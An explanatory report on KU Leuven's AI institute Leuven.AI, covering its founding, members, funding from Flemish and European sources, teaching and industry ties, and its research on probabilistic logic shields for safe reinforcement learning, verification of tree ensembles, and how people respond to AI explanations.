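# Leuven.AI, KU Leuven's AI institute, and its research on trustworthy AI

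## What is Leuven.AI, and who belongs to it?

Leuven.AI is the artificial intelligence institute of KU Leuven, a university in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. It is mainly a network of more than 100 professors, including computer scientists, engineers, medical researchers, linguists, lawyers and philosophers. The professors stay in their own departments, and the institute has a core team of two people. Some members study how to make AI systems safe and explainable, and others study what legal and ethical requirements those systems should meet.

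KU Leuven dates from 1425 and has 15 faculties, with campuses in several Flemish cities. In 2023 it had 64,151 students and 8,157 professors and researchers, by its own count.

### From initiative to institute

AI research in Leuven is much older than the institute, and the university has run a master's programme in the subject since 1988. Bart De Moor dates the idea of bringing the researchers together under one name to 2018 in *The STADIUS Center for Dynamical Systems, Signal Processing, and Data Analytics*, a set of slides on De Moor's engineering division. On 26 November 2019 the university's Academic Council recognised Leuven.AI as an institute, together with three others, for brain research, cancer, and sustainable metals and minerals. SOLVOMET, a metals research centre at the university, reported at the time that all four would start work on 1 January 2020. Many descriptions of Leuven.AI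 therefore give January 2020 as the date of recognition, though that is when it began operating.

The official launch followed on 2 March, most likely in 2020, two months after the start. Media & Learning, an association for educational media, reported in an undated notice that it happened "this year", so 2021 is also possible.

Leuven.AI holds the protected title "Leuven Institute", whose terms explain much of what it can and cannot do. KU Leuven's *Leuven Institutes* (2019) sets out these terms in the words of Luc Sels, then rector. A group must be large enough (Sels thought ten to fifteen senior academics a good number) and work across disciplines. When it applies, a panel first judges whether the idea has potential, and the university's boards then examine a research plan and the group's finances.

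A successful group receives modest support. The university offers seed money for a postdoctoral researcher to act as research manager for three years, renewable once, and sometimes a little administrative help. It does not provide a building, and it expects the institute to support itself after the start-up phase. Sels described an institute as an intellectual home base alongside the faculties and departments, which continue as before.

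Leuven.AI started in January 2020, so two three-year terms would run out at the end of 2025. In 2024 KU Leuven advertised a permanent, full-time research manager post at the institute, which suggests that the university meant to keep it going beyond its seed money.

### What it sets out to do

Leuven.AI has four stated aims, which FRIS's *The KU Leuven Institute for Artificial Intelligence (Leuven.AI)* records in the Flemish public register of research:

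- to unite the university's AI experts in one interdisciplinary centre;
- to foster research, by giving those experts a forum for exchanging ideas and starting projects together;
- to foster education, by offering courses and contributing to degree programmes;
- to offer expertise on all aspects of AI, including its limits and its ethical, legal and social implications.

De Moor's slides add two more practical aims, which are to represent the Leuven AI community inside and outside the university and to find lasting funds for all of this. None of the six aims commits the institute to a research programme of its own. Its first project comes closest, and FRIS lists it as running since 1 January 2020. The project's main scientific goal is to find and help develop showcase applications of AI within KU Leuven, so that the university would be the test case for its own researchers' methods. FRIS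 names no application that came out of the project. The 2024 job advertisement mentions a newer service, "AI as a Service", for spreading AI and its applications across the university, which appears to continue the same goal as a standing activity.

Otherwise, the institute mostly brings people together. De Moor lists a meeting for junior researchers in November 2020 with 130 participants, a matchmaking event in May 2021 for people with possible applications (30 participants and 12 video contributions), and an "AI Café" for junior researchers that began in July 2021 and drew 30 to 60 people each time. A scientific workshop and general assembly followed in June 2022. SAI's *600 Years KU Leuven* announced a Leuven.AI conference starting on 31 August 2025 to mark the university's 600th year and 70 years of AI, with talks by AI pioneers and an exhibition of university laboratories and local companies.

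### Who runs it and who belongs

An executive committee of seven leads the institute, according to its *Members* list as of 27 July 2026. The director is Luc De Raedt, a computer scientist who works on combining machine learning with logical reasoning. The committee also includes four co-directors. De Moor, a mathematical engineer, handles relations with policymakers; Tinne Tuytelaars, who works on computer vision, handles research policy; Tinne De Laet, a specialist in engineering education, handles educational policy; and Roger Vergauwen, a philosopher, is responsible for PhELSI, the group for philosophical, ethical, legal and social questions. The other two members are Johan Suykens, who develops mathematical methods for machine learning and directs the advanced master's programme in AI, and Jan De Bruyne, a professor of IT law.

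Below the executive committee is a steering committee of eleven, whose members share the leadership of four areas.

| Area | Co-leads and their fields |
|---|---|
| Machine learning and data science | Lieven De Lathauwer (tensor methods), Matthew Blaschko (machine learning for images), Jesse Davis (machine learning and its verification) |
| Language, speech and vision | Luc Van Gool (computer vision), Tim Van de Cruys (computational linguistics) |
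| Reasoning, acting and decision-making | Marian Verhelst (chips for AI), Renaud Detry (robotics) |
| Applications of AI | Marc Van Hulle (computational neuroscience), Joost Vennekens (knowledge representation), Alexander Bertrand (biomedical signals), Jochen De Weerdt (business process data) |

Of the remaining members, about 30 work on AI methods, about 40 work on applications, twelve belong to PhELSI, and more than 40 are "affiliated members". The list does not define affiliation, but affiliated members seem to be those whose work is further from AI. Most of them work mainly in another field, very often medicine. They include a historian of the early modern period, an astronomer, an architect, and Peter Tom Jones, who directs the metals institute that the university recognised on the same day as Leuven.AI.

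With the two committees, this comes to roughly 140 people. The separate core team consists of Jens Bürger, the manager, and Stella Gardiki, who provides administrative support.

The figures usually published are rounder. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, keeps a register of AI policies. Its entry *Leuven.AI* (2025), last updated in December 2025, lists more than 100 professors, hundreds of researchers and 500 master's students. De Moor's slides, whose newest figures are from 2022, already listed more than 100 senior researchers and more than 500 master's students. These numbers are better read as rough estimates than as exact counts, and they can't be used to measure growth. According to the 2024 advertisement, the institute spans 11 faculties and 8 campuses.

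Three bodies in this network often appear in the work on trustworthy AI and are easy to confuse with the institute. DTAI, short for Declarative Languages and Artificial Intelligence, is a section of the Department of Computer Science. It specialises in combining learning, where a program finds patterns in data, with reasoning, where a program applies explicit rules. This includes neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with logic. FRIS's *Declarative Languages and Artificial Intelligence (DTAI)* lists 152 current researchers and 323 projects, so the section alone is much larger than the institute's core team. Fourteen people in the methods, applications and PhELSI groups list DTAI as their home section.

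De Bruyne heads CiTiP, the Centre for IT and IP Law, which is a research unit of the law faculty. PhELSI, by contrast, exists only within Leuven.AI. Seven of its twelve listed members are lawyers, four of them from CiTiP, and three are philosophers. The other two are the sociologist Valeria Pulignano and the computer scientist Bettina Berendt, who belongs to DTAI.

### What membership means in practice

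Professors who join Leuven.AI continue to work in their own faculties and departments. Nearly every entry in *Members* outside the committees lists a faculty, a department or both. The institute's manager also works for the university. The 2024 advertisement for that job offered a post "at KU Leuven", based at the institute. AI4Belgium, the national coalition for AI, accordingly calls Leuven.AI an interdisciplinary research network on its *Partners & Founders* page.

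Flemish higher-education law gives a university the economic rights in inventions that its salaried researchers make in the course of their research. This applies to members of the institute as it does to other KU Leuven researchers, so a patentable result from a member's laboratory belongs to the university unless a grant or a contract with a company divides the rights differently.

Grants work in much the same way. De Raedt won an Advanced Grant in April 2024 from the European Research Council, the EU's main funder of individual scientists, and KU Leuven (2024) introduced him first as a professor in the Department of Computer Science and then as manager of Leuven.AI. These grants go to established researchers on their own record and are usually worth up to €2.5 million over five years. Leuven.AI is not the named funder of any of the ten newest DTAI projects in FRIS. Eight run on money listed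 as the university's own budget, one on its Special Research Fund and one on a fellowship from the Research Foundation – Flanders.

Leuven.AI appears on a paper when a member lists it as an affiliation alongside their department. DTAI's profile page *Luc De Raedt* similarly lists KU Leuven, DTAI and Leuven.AI together. The 2019 terms control which groups may call themselves a Leuven Institute, but they set no test for individual papers. The name on a paper therefore shows that an author belongs to the network, but it is weak evidence that the institute started, funded or checked the work.

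The institute's headline figures are totals across its members. De Moor reports over 800 publications in 2021, 63 doctorates in the academic year 2021/22 with a Leuven.AI supervisor or co-supervisor, and 12 grants from the European Research Council. The departments would presumably have done most of this work anyway, since the laboratories, the master's programme and many of the professors were there before 2020.

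The institute might put people in contact who would otherwise not meet, though this is harder to count. A small example is the doctorate in law of Nathalie Smuha, now a member of PhELSI. De Raedt, a computer scientist, sat on the supervisory committee, and Vergauwen supervised Smuha's parallel studies in philosophy. The institute is meant to encourage this kind of exchange, though professors can also arrange it without an institute.

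### Trustworthy AI and its seven requirements

Neither version of the institute's mission contains the word "trustworthy". The term comes from the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, which an expert group appointed by the European Commission published in April 2019. Under the guidelines, AI is trustworthy if it is lawful, ethical and robust. Robustness covers both the technology and its social setting, because a system can do harm without anyone intending it. *WORKING TOGETHER FOR RESPONSIBLE AI*, by ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that builds on the expert group's work, uses almost the same formula. The guidelines are voluntary, and they make the idea usable by breaking it down into seven requirements that a system should meet throughout its life.

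*Members* lists departments but not research topics, so matching people to requirements relies on their posts, projects and papers. The matches are loose, and several members would fit more than one requirement.

1. Human agency and oversight. People should be able to make informed decisions about a system, supervise it and overrule it. Davis works on this through a professorial chair that the compressor maker Atlas Copco funds, where one goal is better integration between the machine and the human expert.

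2. Technical robustness and safety. A system should resist attack, behave reliably and have a fallback when something goes wrong. The same chair covers model verification, meaning checks on whether a trained model has a required property. De Raedt and Giuseppe Marra, also of DTAI, use logical rules to keep learning systems within safe limits.

3. Privacy and data governance. This covers the protection of personal data, its quality and who may have access to it. Several CiTiP lawyers work on data protection, among them Peggy Valcke and Anton Vedder. On the technical side, De Moor's division counts privacy, security and encryption among its themes and has projects on handling health data securely.

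4. Transparency. Users should know that they are dealing with an AI system, and its decisions should be traceable and open to explanation. Katrien Verbert, who works on human-computer interaction, studies explanations from the point of view of the people who have to use them.

5. Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness. Systems should avoid unfair bias and be accessible to everyone. Berendt has worked for years on software that looks for discrimination in data, and argued in a 2017 paper in the journal *Big Data* for keeping human judgement in that process.

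6. Societal and environmental well-being. The guidelines ask developers to consider the effects on society, democracy and the natural world. Pulignano studies work and employment. For the environmental half, the closest match is hardware: Verhelst and Wannes Meert helped design a chip for probabilistic reasoning that performs 248 billion operations per second for each watt of power.

7. Accountability. Someone must answer for a system's results, auditors must be able to examine it, and people it harms need a way to seek redress. De Bruyne came to AI from this side, with a doctorate on the liability of companies that certify other people's products, followed by research on liability for damage that AI systems cause.

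Some of the work spans more than one of these areas. Vennekens wrote a summary of a week-long seminar on responsible and trustworthy AI with Belle, Chockler and two other researchers. The five came from Edinburgh, London, IBM and Leuven. The seminar took place in March 2024 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. Its subjects included causal machine learning, which tries to establish what caused an outcome and so matters for both explanation and accountability.

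The members cover all seven requirements, but unevenly. A large computer science section works on safety, and a law centre works on privacy and accountability. No comparable group works on AI's environmental impact, and chip design counts towards that requirement only because an efficient processor uses less electricity.

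## Who pays for the work, and what does the institute teach and share?

Most of the traceable money for AI research in Leuven is public, and it goes to the members' laboratories, not to the institute. Part of it comes from a Flemish government plan whose main purpose is to get companies to use AI. Much of the rest comes from funds that let researchers propose their own subjects. The institute is more visible in teaching, public events and connecting people.

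### The Flemish AI plan

The Flemish government launched its AI plan in March 2019 with a budget of €32 million a year. Philippe Muyters, then innovation minister, said that Flanders lacked the scale and public budgets of the United States or China, according to The Brussels Times' *Flanders launches action plan on artificial intelligence*. The plan concentrates its research money on areas where Flemish groups were already strong and where companies wanted results.

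The OECD's *Flemish Policy Plan AI* (2025) divides the yearly budget into €12 million for basic research, €15 million for use by companies, and €5 million for training, public awareness and ethics. The business part reserves money for AI proposals within subsidy schemes that already existed.

The research part started on 1 July 2019. It funds work from formulating a concept to testing it in a laboratory, well short of a finished product. Imec, a large research centre for chips and digital technology in Leuven, coordinates it. For the first cycle, the table below follows *The three parts more in detail*, a description by EWI, the Flemish department for economy, science and innovation. The second cycle's budget comes from *Beleids- en Begrotingstoelichting Economie, Wetenschap, Innovatie en Industrie*, the policy and budget note for 2026 by Flemish minister-president Diependaele.

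| | First cycle | Second cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Period | July 2019 to 2023 | January 2024 to December 2028 |
| Research budget | About €12 million a year | €14 million a year, plus €200,000 for additional research |
| Partners | Five Flemish universities, imec, VIB (biotechnology), VITO (environment and energy), Flanders Make (manufacturing) and Sirris (industrial technology) | The same ten, plus ILVO (agriculture, fisheries and food) |
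| Research challenges | Complex decisions from data; AI on local devices; cooperation between AI systems; human-like AI | AI-driven data science; situated AI, which works with people in changing surroundings |
| Fields of use | Health, industry, government and citizens | Health, industry, planet and energy, society |

The research budget grew by about a sixth between the cycles, but that may not pay for more research, because staff costs made up 73% of the money in the first cycle and rise automatically with inflation.

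KU Leuven is one of the five universities. EWI gives a single sum for all the partners, so the university's share is unclear. In the first cycle, about 90 professors, 100 senior researchers and 150 doctoral students took part across Flanders. De Moor describes the role of Leuven.AI's members as "prominent", and some of their work overlaps with the programme's. De Moor's own division, for example, works on predicting how long patients will stay in hospital, which is one of the programme's test applications.

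*De evaluatie van het Vlaams Beleidsplan Artificiële Intelligentie* (2023), which van der Graaf, Scholten and colleagues at the consultancy Technopolis wrote for the government, is the most thorough evaluation of the plan so far. They judged the research to be of high quality and often internationally leading. A panel of experts also thought the partners had achieved more together than they would have with separate grants. The programme received about €55 million in total, and its researchers raised much more than that from other funders, though relatively little of it was private.

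The results for companies were weaker. In a Flemish survey, firms' use of AI hardly changed between 2021 and 2022, although a year is a short time to expect much change. Some of the software "toolboxes" the researchers offered were closer to collections of code. Van der Graaf and colleagues attributed part of the problem to weak links between the plan's three parts, with too little connecting the research to the companies that might use it.

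They also found that the plan had almost no measurable goals. The research programme had one, to raise the number of organisations involved from 200 to 300, and easily exceeded it. The plan's overall aim was to "give an impulse" to digitalisation, which almost any result would meet. The evaluation therefore gives good evidence that the research was strong, but much weaker evidence that the plan changed the Flemish economy.

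The most relevant change for trustworthy AI in the second cycle is a new theme, Responsible AI, that runs across the whole programme. The description of situated AI includes safety and trustworthiness as requirements, and one planned application is an AI system that explains itself in conversation. The programme now funds safety alongside aims such as efficiency and productivity.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

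The research programme kept its funding for 2026, and Diependaele scheduled a mid-term review by an international advisory board. After evaluating the supporting activities in 2025, the government was still considering whether and how to continue the Flemish AI Academy, which trains researchers and professionals, and amai!, which involves citizens in AI research. It dropped a growth subsidy for small companies, one of the schemes that had attracted too few applicants under the AI plan.

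In June 2026 the government gave the five universities €10 million to develop a framework for AI in education, according to Belga News Agency's *Flemish universities to develop AI framework for education* (2026). They are to work with universities of applied sciences, research institutions and companies on how pupils can use AI safely and how it can help teachers. Schools will still decide whether and how to use AI. The money is part of a broader AI strategy, under which a new High AI Council will advise on AI in the public sector and its effects on jobs.

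Researchers should also get better access to computing power. ELIXIR Belgium's *Belgian AI Factory Antenna* describes a three-year, €10 million project that connects Belgian users to large European computing centres in Finland and Germany. A European computing partnership pays half, and Belgium's federal and regional governments pay the rest.

### Other public funders

The Research Foundation – Flanders (FWO) provides more Flemish money for academic AI research than the AI plan does. It spent about €22 million on fundamental and basic AI research in 2024, according to the OECD's *Research Foundation Flanders* (2025). That is about 1.5 times what the AI research programme receives in a year. Researchers propose the subjects of FWO-funded work, whereas the AI programme starts from challenges and applications agreed with its partners.

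The university's own funds include the Special Research Fund, which the Flemish government finances and the university distributes among its researchers. Diependaele planned to save a combined €49 million in 2026 on six items, including this fund. Many of DTAI's newest projects run on university money, so cuts to these funds could affect a Leuven laboratory more than a change in the AI plan.

European Research Council grants are tied to individual researchers. De Moor lists seven such grants in the STADIUS division between 2010 and 2020, six of them from before Leuven.AI opened. Van der Graaf and colleagues cite such grants as a sign of the Flemish plan's scientific impact. The same grant can count as a success for a researcher, a university institute and a government plan, so adding their totals would count some money twice.

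EU networks mainly pay for cooperation. TAILOR, whose full name begins "Foundations of Trustworthy AI", ran with EU funding from September 2020 to August 2023. STADIUS's *TAILOR* describes the project's purpose as building a network of research centres that combine learning from data, optimisation (finding the best option under given constraints) and logical reasoning. That combination was close to what DTAI already did. Leuven.AI members also took part in ELISE and AI4Media, two of TAILOR's three sister projects.

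KU Leuven has its own unit in ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, a longer-lasting network of leading machine learning researchers. The unit's research agenda covers the foundations of machine learning, vision and language, biomedical uses, and efficient hardware. ELLIS's *Unit Leuven* dates the unit to 1 January 2019, although the network did not announce its first 17 units until December of that year. In April 2026 ELLIS extended 25 units that had reapplied, but did not name them in its notice. TAILOR's title includes trustworthiness, but the Leuven unit's agenda has no separate heading for it.

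### The Knowledge Centre Data & Society

The Flemish plan's main investment in law and ethics is the Knowledge Centre Data & Society. CiTiP runs it with research groups at Vrije Universiteit Brussel and Ghent University, and contributes the legal expertise. According to EWI, the centre receives a subsidy of €750,000 a year, a little over 2% of the plan's original budget. In return, it makes policy recommendations, writes guidelines for companies and surveys Flemish citizens about AI.

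One of its tools deals with AI literacy, which roughly means knowing enough about an AI system to use it sensibly. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, has included a duty on AI literacy since February 2025. Knowledge Centre Data & Society's *De verplichting van de AI Act m.b.t. AI-geletterdheid in 4 vragen*, dated August 2026, covers what the duty means, how an organisation can meet it, who supervises it, and what the penalties are.

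The tool is useful partly because the law has changed. Organisations that supplied or used AI systems used to have to ensure, as far as possible, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since an amendment, they only have to take measures that support its development. The centre reads this as a duty to make an effort, with no requirement to test employees. However, organisations that use high-risk systems must still assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, so one that relaxed all its training because of the amendment could break the law.

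The centre also advises government. Knowledge Centre Data & Society's *Geef je AI-principes een ruggengraat* describes the centre's work with UNESCO and the Flemish digital agency on a shared approach to governing AI within the Flemish administration. For its new agreement with the centre, the government wanted more answers to concrete questions from industry and policymakers. This may make the advice more practical, but leaves less room for questions that neither group is asking. The centre was still active in December 2026, when it reported on three sessions it had held at the Flanders AI Forum.

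The centre's effect is hard to judge because its evaluators, van der Graaf and colleagues, did not measure whether it had improved anyone's knowledge. People they interviewed did speak well of it.

### Teaching

The Advanced Master in Artificial Intelligence, which dates from 1988, is a one-year programme in English for students who already have a degree. They specialise in engineering and computer science, speech and language technology, or big data analytics. De Moor says it has more than 300 students a year. The figure of 500 often cited for Leuven.AI covers all its AI-related master's programmes, including computer science and mathematical engineering.

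The programme has included a course on the philosophy of mind and AI and another on privacy and big data. Students therefore encounter some ethical questions, but most of the degree is technical.

Other courses are for people who don't plan to become AI specialists. The university offers AI for Everyone, a course open to students from all fields, and a Dutch version of Elements of AI, a free online introduction from Finland. It also offers a postgraduate programme on big data in business and has developed an advanced master's in AI for business and industry. The institute helps coordinate and publicise new programmes, while the faculties award the degrees.

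Smuha organises the summer school on the law, ethics and policy of AI at the law faculty for students, researchers and professionals from different fields. It teaches lawyers and policymakers enough about the technology to regulate it, and introduces technical people to the law. It reaches far fewer students than the master's programme, but spends far more of its time on the questions behind trustworthy AI.

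### Stories and a conference

Leuven.AI Stories is a collection of blog posts about AI research and education at KU Leuven. AIhub's *Leuven.AI Stories* describes it as a way to connect the university's specialists with people in industry and society, whether or not they know anything about AI. It is one of the few products that carry the institute's name alone.

The largest public event was the anniversary conference from 31 August to 2 September 2025. Its title referred to 70 years of AI, presumably counting from 1955, when the term "artificial intelligence" appeared in a proposal for a research workshop. Many of the invited pioneers had roots at KU Leuven. The programme included robotics, language, vision, AI hardware, and the philosophy and regulation of AI. Some sessions were for researchers and others for the general public.

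### Ties with industry

The conference also involved companies. Datashift (2025), a data consultancy, announced that it was a gold sponsor and that its senior AI governance consultant, Samantha Brooks, would give a keynote. Brooks planned to argue that policymakers focus on large general models, while engineers in companies work on narrower tools such as mortgage simulators and chatbots. In return for its sponsorship and practical experience, Datashift could promote itself to an audience that probably included future clients and employees. The announcement does not link the keynote to the sponsorship, but it also does not mention any rule against sponsors helping to choose speakers.

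Funded chairs last longer than conference sponsorships. Atlas Copco funds Davis's chair and in return gets research on problems that matter for industrial equipment. In the Flemish programme's joint projects, companies and public bodies provide real data and practical requirements, and the researchers provide methods. These projects include raising the output of wind turbines, maintaining factory machines and matching job seekers with vacancies.

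Spin-offs take research out of the university. De Moor lists companies from the STADIUS division that worked on industrial control (1995), payment fraud (2000), drug discovery (2005) and clinical genetics (2008). All four are older than Leuven.AI. The American company Agilent later bought the genetics firm, and the German company Software AG bought TrendMiner, another spin-off, which analyses industrial data. The university owns its researchers' inventions, so a spin-off normally needs a licence to use them, which can earn the university money.

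The institute's practical help is mostly for colleagues. Its AI Starter Package combined education, research, collaboration and funding to encourage new applications. AI as a Service seems to work similarly, with the institute providing expertise to researchers in other fields who bring it a problem.

The clearest documented safeguard is outside review. EWI reports that an international panel examines the Flemish research programme every year, in addition to the mid-term review in 2026. These reviews can catch weak research or a poor choice of subjects, but they do not cover the conference's sponsors or the chairs that companies fund directly.

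## How do its computer scientists try to make AI safe, checkable and explainable?

At Leuven.AI, De Raedt and Marra build safety rules into AI systems while the systems are learning, Davis's group checks models after training, and Verbert's group tests how people respond when a system explains itself. Most of this work is on systems much smaller and simpler than the large language models behind today's chatbots.

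### Safety rules for an agent that learns

In reinforcement learning, a program (the "agent") learns by trial and error. It observes its situation, or state, chooses an action and receives a reward. Over many attempts, it shifts towards the actions that earned more reward. Its policy, written π(a|s), is the probability that it takes action a in state s. An agent that learns about crashes only from its rewards has to crash many times before it learns to avoid them.

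One remedy is a shield. A conventional shield rejects any action that breaks its safety rules. This works well when the safe actions are known with certainty, but a sensor may give only a 60% chance that something is in the way, and a conventional shield has to round that to yes or no. The agent also learns as if it had freely chosen the actions that got through, so it can settle on a poor policy even if its safety information is perfect.

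In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023), Yang, Marra and colleagues proposed a shield that uses the probabilities directly. Three of the four authors, including De Raedt, listed Leuven.AI as an affiliation. The method is typical of neurosymbolic AI in that a neural network turns an image or sensor reading into probabilities, and a logic program reasons with them.

The logic program is written in ProbLog, a language that De Raedt and two colleagues introduced in 2007. The program contains facts with probabilities, such as an obstacle ahead with probability 0.8, and if-then rules that connect them. To find the probability of a conclusion, ProbLog considers every combination of true and false facts and adds up the probabilities of those in which the conclusion holds.

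For example, a car has an obstacle ahead with probability 0.8, and one rule gives a 0.9 chance of a crash if the car accelerates towards an obstacle. The chance of a crash after accelerating is then 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so the probability that accelerating is safe, P(safe|s,a), is 0.28.

The shield uses these safety probabilities to turn the old policy π into a new one, π⁺:

π⁺(a|s) = P(safe|s,a) × π(a|s) / P_π(safe|s)

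The denominator is the average safety of the old policy, with each action weighted by how likely the agent is to choose it. Actions safer than this average become more likely, and less safe ones become less likely.

Suppose the agent would accelerate half the time and that all its other actions are perfectly safe. The average safety is then 0.5 × 0.28 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.64. The formula lowers the probability of accelerating to 0.28 × 0.5 / 0.64, or about 0.22, and raises the chance of a safe step from 64% to 84%. The car would still accelerate towards a probable obstacle about one time in five, so the formula alone gives somewhat less protection than the word "shield" suggests.

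Yang and colleagues prove that the new policy is never less safe than the old one. The new policy's safety equals the average of the squared safety values divided by their average, and an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average. But the proof uses the safety probabilities in the program, which count accelerating on ice as safe if nobody has written a rule about ice.

Training makes the agent safer over time. ProbLog's calculations are differentiable, so the training procedure can calculate how a small change in the neural network would change the policy's safety. Yang and colleagues add a penalty for unsafe policies, which is zero when a policy is completely safe. The program also computes the safety of every available action, so the agent learns about dangerous actions without trying them.

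They tested the method on three simple games: collecting stars while avoiding fires, a version of Pac-Man, and a car race in which driving onto the grass counted as a violation. With noisy sensors, their agent committed 51% fewer violations during training than an unshielded one and 25% fewer than one with a conventional shield. It also earned slightly more reward than either. In the car race, the conventional shield led to 18% more violations than having no shield, even with perfect sensors, because the sensors did not capture the car's momentum.

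The shield's main weakness is that it normally looks only one step ahead. Yang and colleagues tried looking further ahead in Pac-Man, with the results below. ProbLog compiles the rules into a "circuit" before using them, and lower violation scores are better.

| Steps ahead | Sensors needed | Circuit size | Evaluation time (seconds) | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 116 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
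| 2 | 12 | 1,073 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 24 | 8,246 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 40 | 373,676 | 27.39 | Not reported |

Looking two or three steps ahead clearly helps, but an evaluation at four steps takes almost half a minute, which is far too slow for a car.

### From single steps to whole manoeuvres

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) use less computation to look ahead by applying the shield to whole manoeuvres, such as driving to the next junction. The Flemish AI programme and De Raedt's European grant helped fund the work.

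The safety of a manoeuvre is the safety of its next step multiplied by the safety of the rest. If the next step is 90% safe and the rest is 80% safe, the whole manoeuvre is 72% safe. If the manoeuvre ends after the next step, the rest counts as 100% safe. Because the same action can have different outcomes, the estimate is an average over them.

The agent can learn these values without a model of how its surroundings behave. A small neural network, the safety critic, starts with a guess for each manoeuvre. After every step, the training procedure moves that guess closer to the value that the multiplication rule gives. Ascari and colleagues prove that the rule has exactly one solution if every manoeuvre ends within a fixed number of steps. The shield then reweights the manoeuvres with the formula that Yang and colleagues used for single actions.

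The tests took place in LogiCity, a simulated city on a grid. The larger of two maps measured 43 by 43 cells and had a military zone that was always off limits. During school hours, pedestrians also blocked the shortest route, so the agent had to learn a long detour. It could choose among four manoeuvres, each taking it to the next junction in one direction. Ascari and colleagues averaged the results over 10 training runs with different random starting values.

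On this map, an agent that learned its safety critic during training committed 87% fewer violations than an agent with the same manoeuvres but no shield. It committed 83% fewer than an agent that used a Lagrangian method, a standard technique that penalises violations and adjusts the size of the penalty during training. The 87% figure is more informative because both agents had the same manoeuvres, so the difference must come from the shield.

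When the critic was trained beforehand, there were almost no violations. But this requires a separate round of data collection, which could cause accidents on a real road.

The older one-step shield also had few violations on the large map, but its agent never learned to reach the goal. Unshielded agents that chose one step at a time failed too, so the long route was probably the problem. The smaller map allows a fairer comparison, because every method learned to reach the goal there. It simulated momentum by giving the agent a 30% chance at each step of having to repeat its previous action. The new method had 75% fewer violations than the one-step shield when the critic learned during training, and 98% fewer when the critic had learned beforehand.

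These improvements are large, but they were measured in simple environments. People supplied the four manoeuvres, and Ascari and colleagues assumed that the safety rules were correct and the sensors free of noise. In 2023, handling noisy sensors was one of the main reasons for using probabilities, so the last assumption is a step back. The school-hours setting also did not change during an attempt. The agent normally finishes a manoeuvre before choosing another, so the tests provide little evidence of how it would handle a danger that appears halfway. Ascari and colleagues suggest a realistic driving simulator as the next step.

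Neither paper tests a language model, and the method would not transfer easily to ordinary text generation. A shield needs a list of possible actions and a safety probability for each one. In text generation, the actions would be many thousands of possible word fragments, and a single fragment is rarely safe or unsafe by itself.

This approach is better suited to a language model that acts through a limited set of tools, for example by sending an email, deleting a file or making a payment. A rule could make the model less likely to send customer data outside a company. Someone would still have to write the rules, and another model would have to recognise customer data reliably.

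*VeriPlan* (2025), a related approach developed elsewhere, combines a language model that writes plans with a model checker, a program that tests whether a plan satisfies formal rules. Users can adjust how flexible the rules are. The checker tests a finished plan, which avoids the problem of judging single words, but it can only enforce what the rules express.

### Checking a finished model

Davis's group works on tree ensembles, which are common for data in tables, such as insurance claims. A decision tree puts the input through a series of tests, such as whether a temperature is below 80 degrees, until it reaches an endpoint, or leaf, that holds a number. An ensemble adds up the numbers from many trees. Each tree is easy to read, but nobody can see at a glance what a few hundred will do together.

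Testing such a model on examples can reveal a fault but can't prove that there is none. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) introduced Veritas, a program that can provide such a proof. Veritas searches for the highest or lowest output that a model can give under certain conditions, and many safety questions can be put in that form. For robustness, it checks whether any small change to an input could push the output past the threshold that changes the decision. For fairness, it checks whether two people who differ only in something like sex or age could receive very different scores.

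Two tiny trees are enough to show how it works. Suppose that they score the risk that a machine will fail:

- Tree A gives 1 point if the temperature is below 80 degrees, and 5 points otherwise.
- Tree B gives 4 points if the temperature is below 60 degrees, and 2 points otherwise.

An alarm goes off at 8 points. The highest leaves of the two trees add up to 5 + 4 = 9, but one requires a temperature above 80 degrees and the other a temperature below 60, so no machine can reach both.

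Veritas builds combinations one tree at a time and keeps only compatible leaves. It starts with the upper bound of 9. If it picks the 5 in tree A, the best compatible leaf in tree B is 2, for a total of 7. If it picks the 1, the total can be at most 1 + 4 = 5. It follows the more promising branch first, reaches 7, and can stop there because the other branch cannot do better. The highest possible score is therefore 7, so the alarm can never go off. That would be a serious fault in a real alarm, and testing on normal machines could not have proved it.

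With hundreds of trees, there can be too many combinations to find an exact answer in a reasonable time. Veritas can then stop early and still report a correct upper bound. It can also use a less conservative search to find a good complete combination, which gives a lower bound and an input that produces it. Engineers can add that input to the training data or use it to find out what went wrong.

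Devos and colleagues compared Veritas with MERGE, the leading method at the time. On 12,600 calculations about handwritten digits, Veritas was faster in 98% of cases and more than 1,000 times faster in 59%. On randomly generated questions about four other datasets, it found the exact answer three to five times as often as MERGE. These results date from 2020, so they don't show how Veritas compares with today's best tools.

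They also used Veritas on a football model, which estimated the chance of a goal within the next ten actions, to search for situations in which a backwards pass would raise that chance. Veritas found a cut-back, a pass from near the goal line to a teammate further out, which is a well-known way to score.

The digit tests compared only two digits at a time, which can mislead. A slightly altered 5 might score higher as a 4 than as a 5, but higher still as a 9, so the model would not classify it as a 4. In 2024, Davis's group published a correction for models with more than two classes that considers all the classes together.

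Veritas does not work on large language models. It relies on the way trees divide all possible inputs into boxes, each with one fixed output, and a language model has no comparable structure to search. Veritas also needs a precise statement to prove, such as "the score never exceeds 8", and "the answer is never harmful" is not precise. Veritas could still check a tree ensemble that works alongside a language model, such as one that scores payments for fraud before an AI agent makes them.

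### What explanations do to people

According to imec, Verbert leads the Augment research group with Vero Vanden Abeele. *Designing and Personalising Hybrid Health Explanations for Lay Users* (2026), one of the group's larger recent studies, describes an app that researchers built to advise people with chronic muscle and joint pain, and six ways they designed to explain its recommendations. In interviews and trials with 11 people, the favourite was feature importance, which shows the factors that counted most towards a recommendation. Participants had problems with explanations that drew attention to negative emotions.

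The main comparison, with 262 participants, tested explanations that took a single form against a "hybrid" explanation that combined feature importance with text. Participants rated the hybrid significantly higher for trust, transparency, persuasiveness, usefulness and satisfaction, but people who enjoy thinking problems through preferred the single forms.

All these gains concern what people thought of the explanations and don't show that anyone chose better exercises or had less pain. The app also followed fixed rules, so the true reasons for its advice were available, which they often aren't for a neural network.

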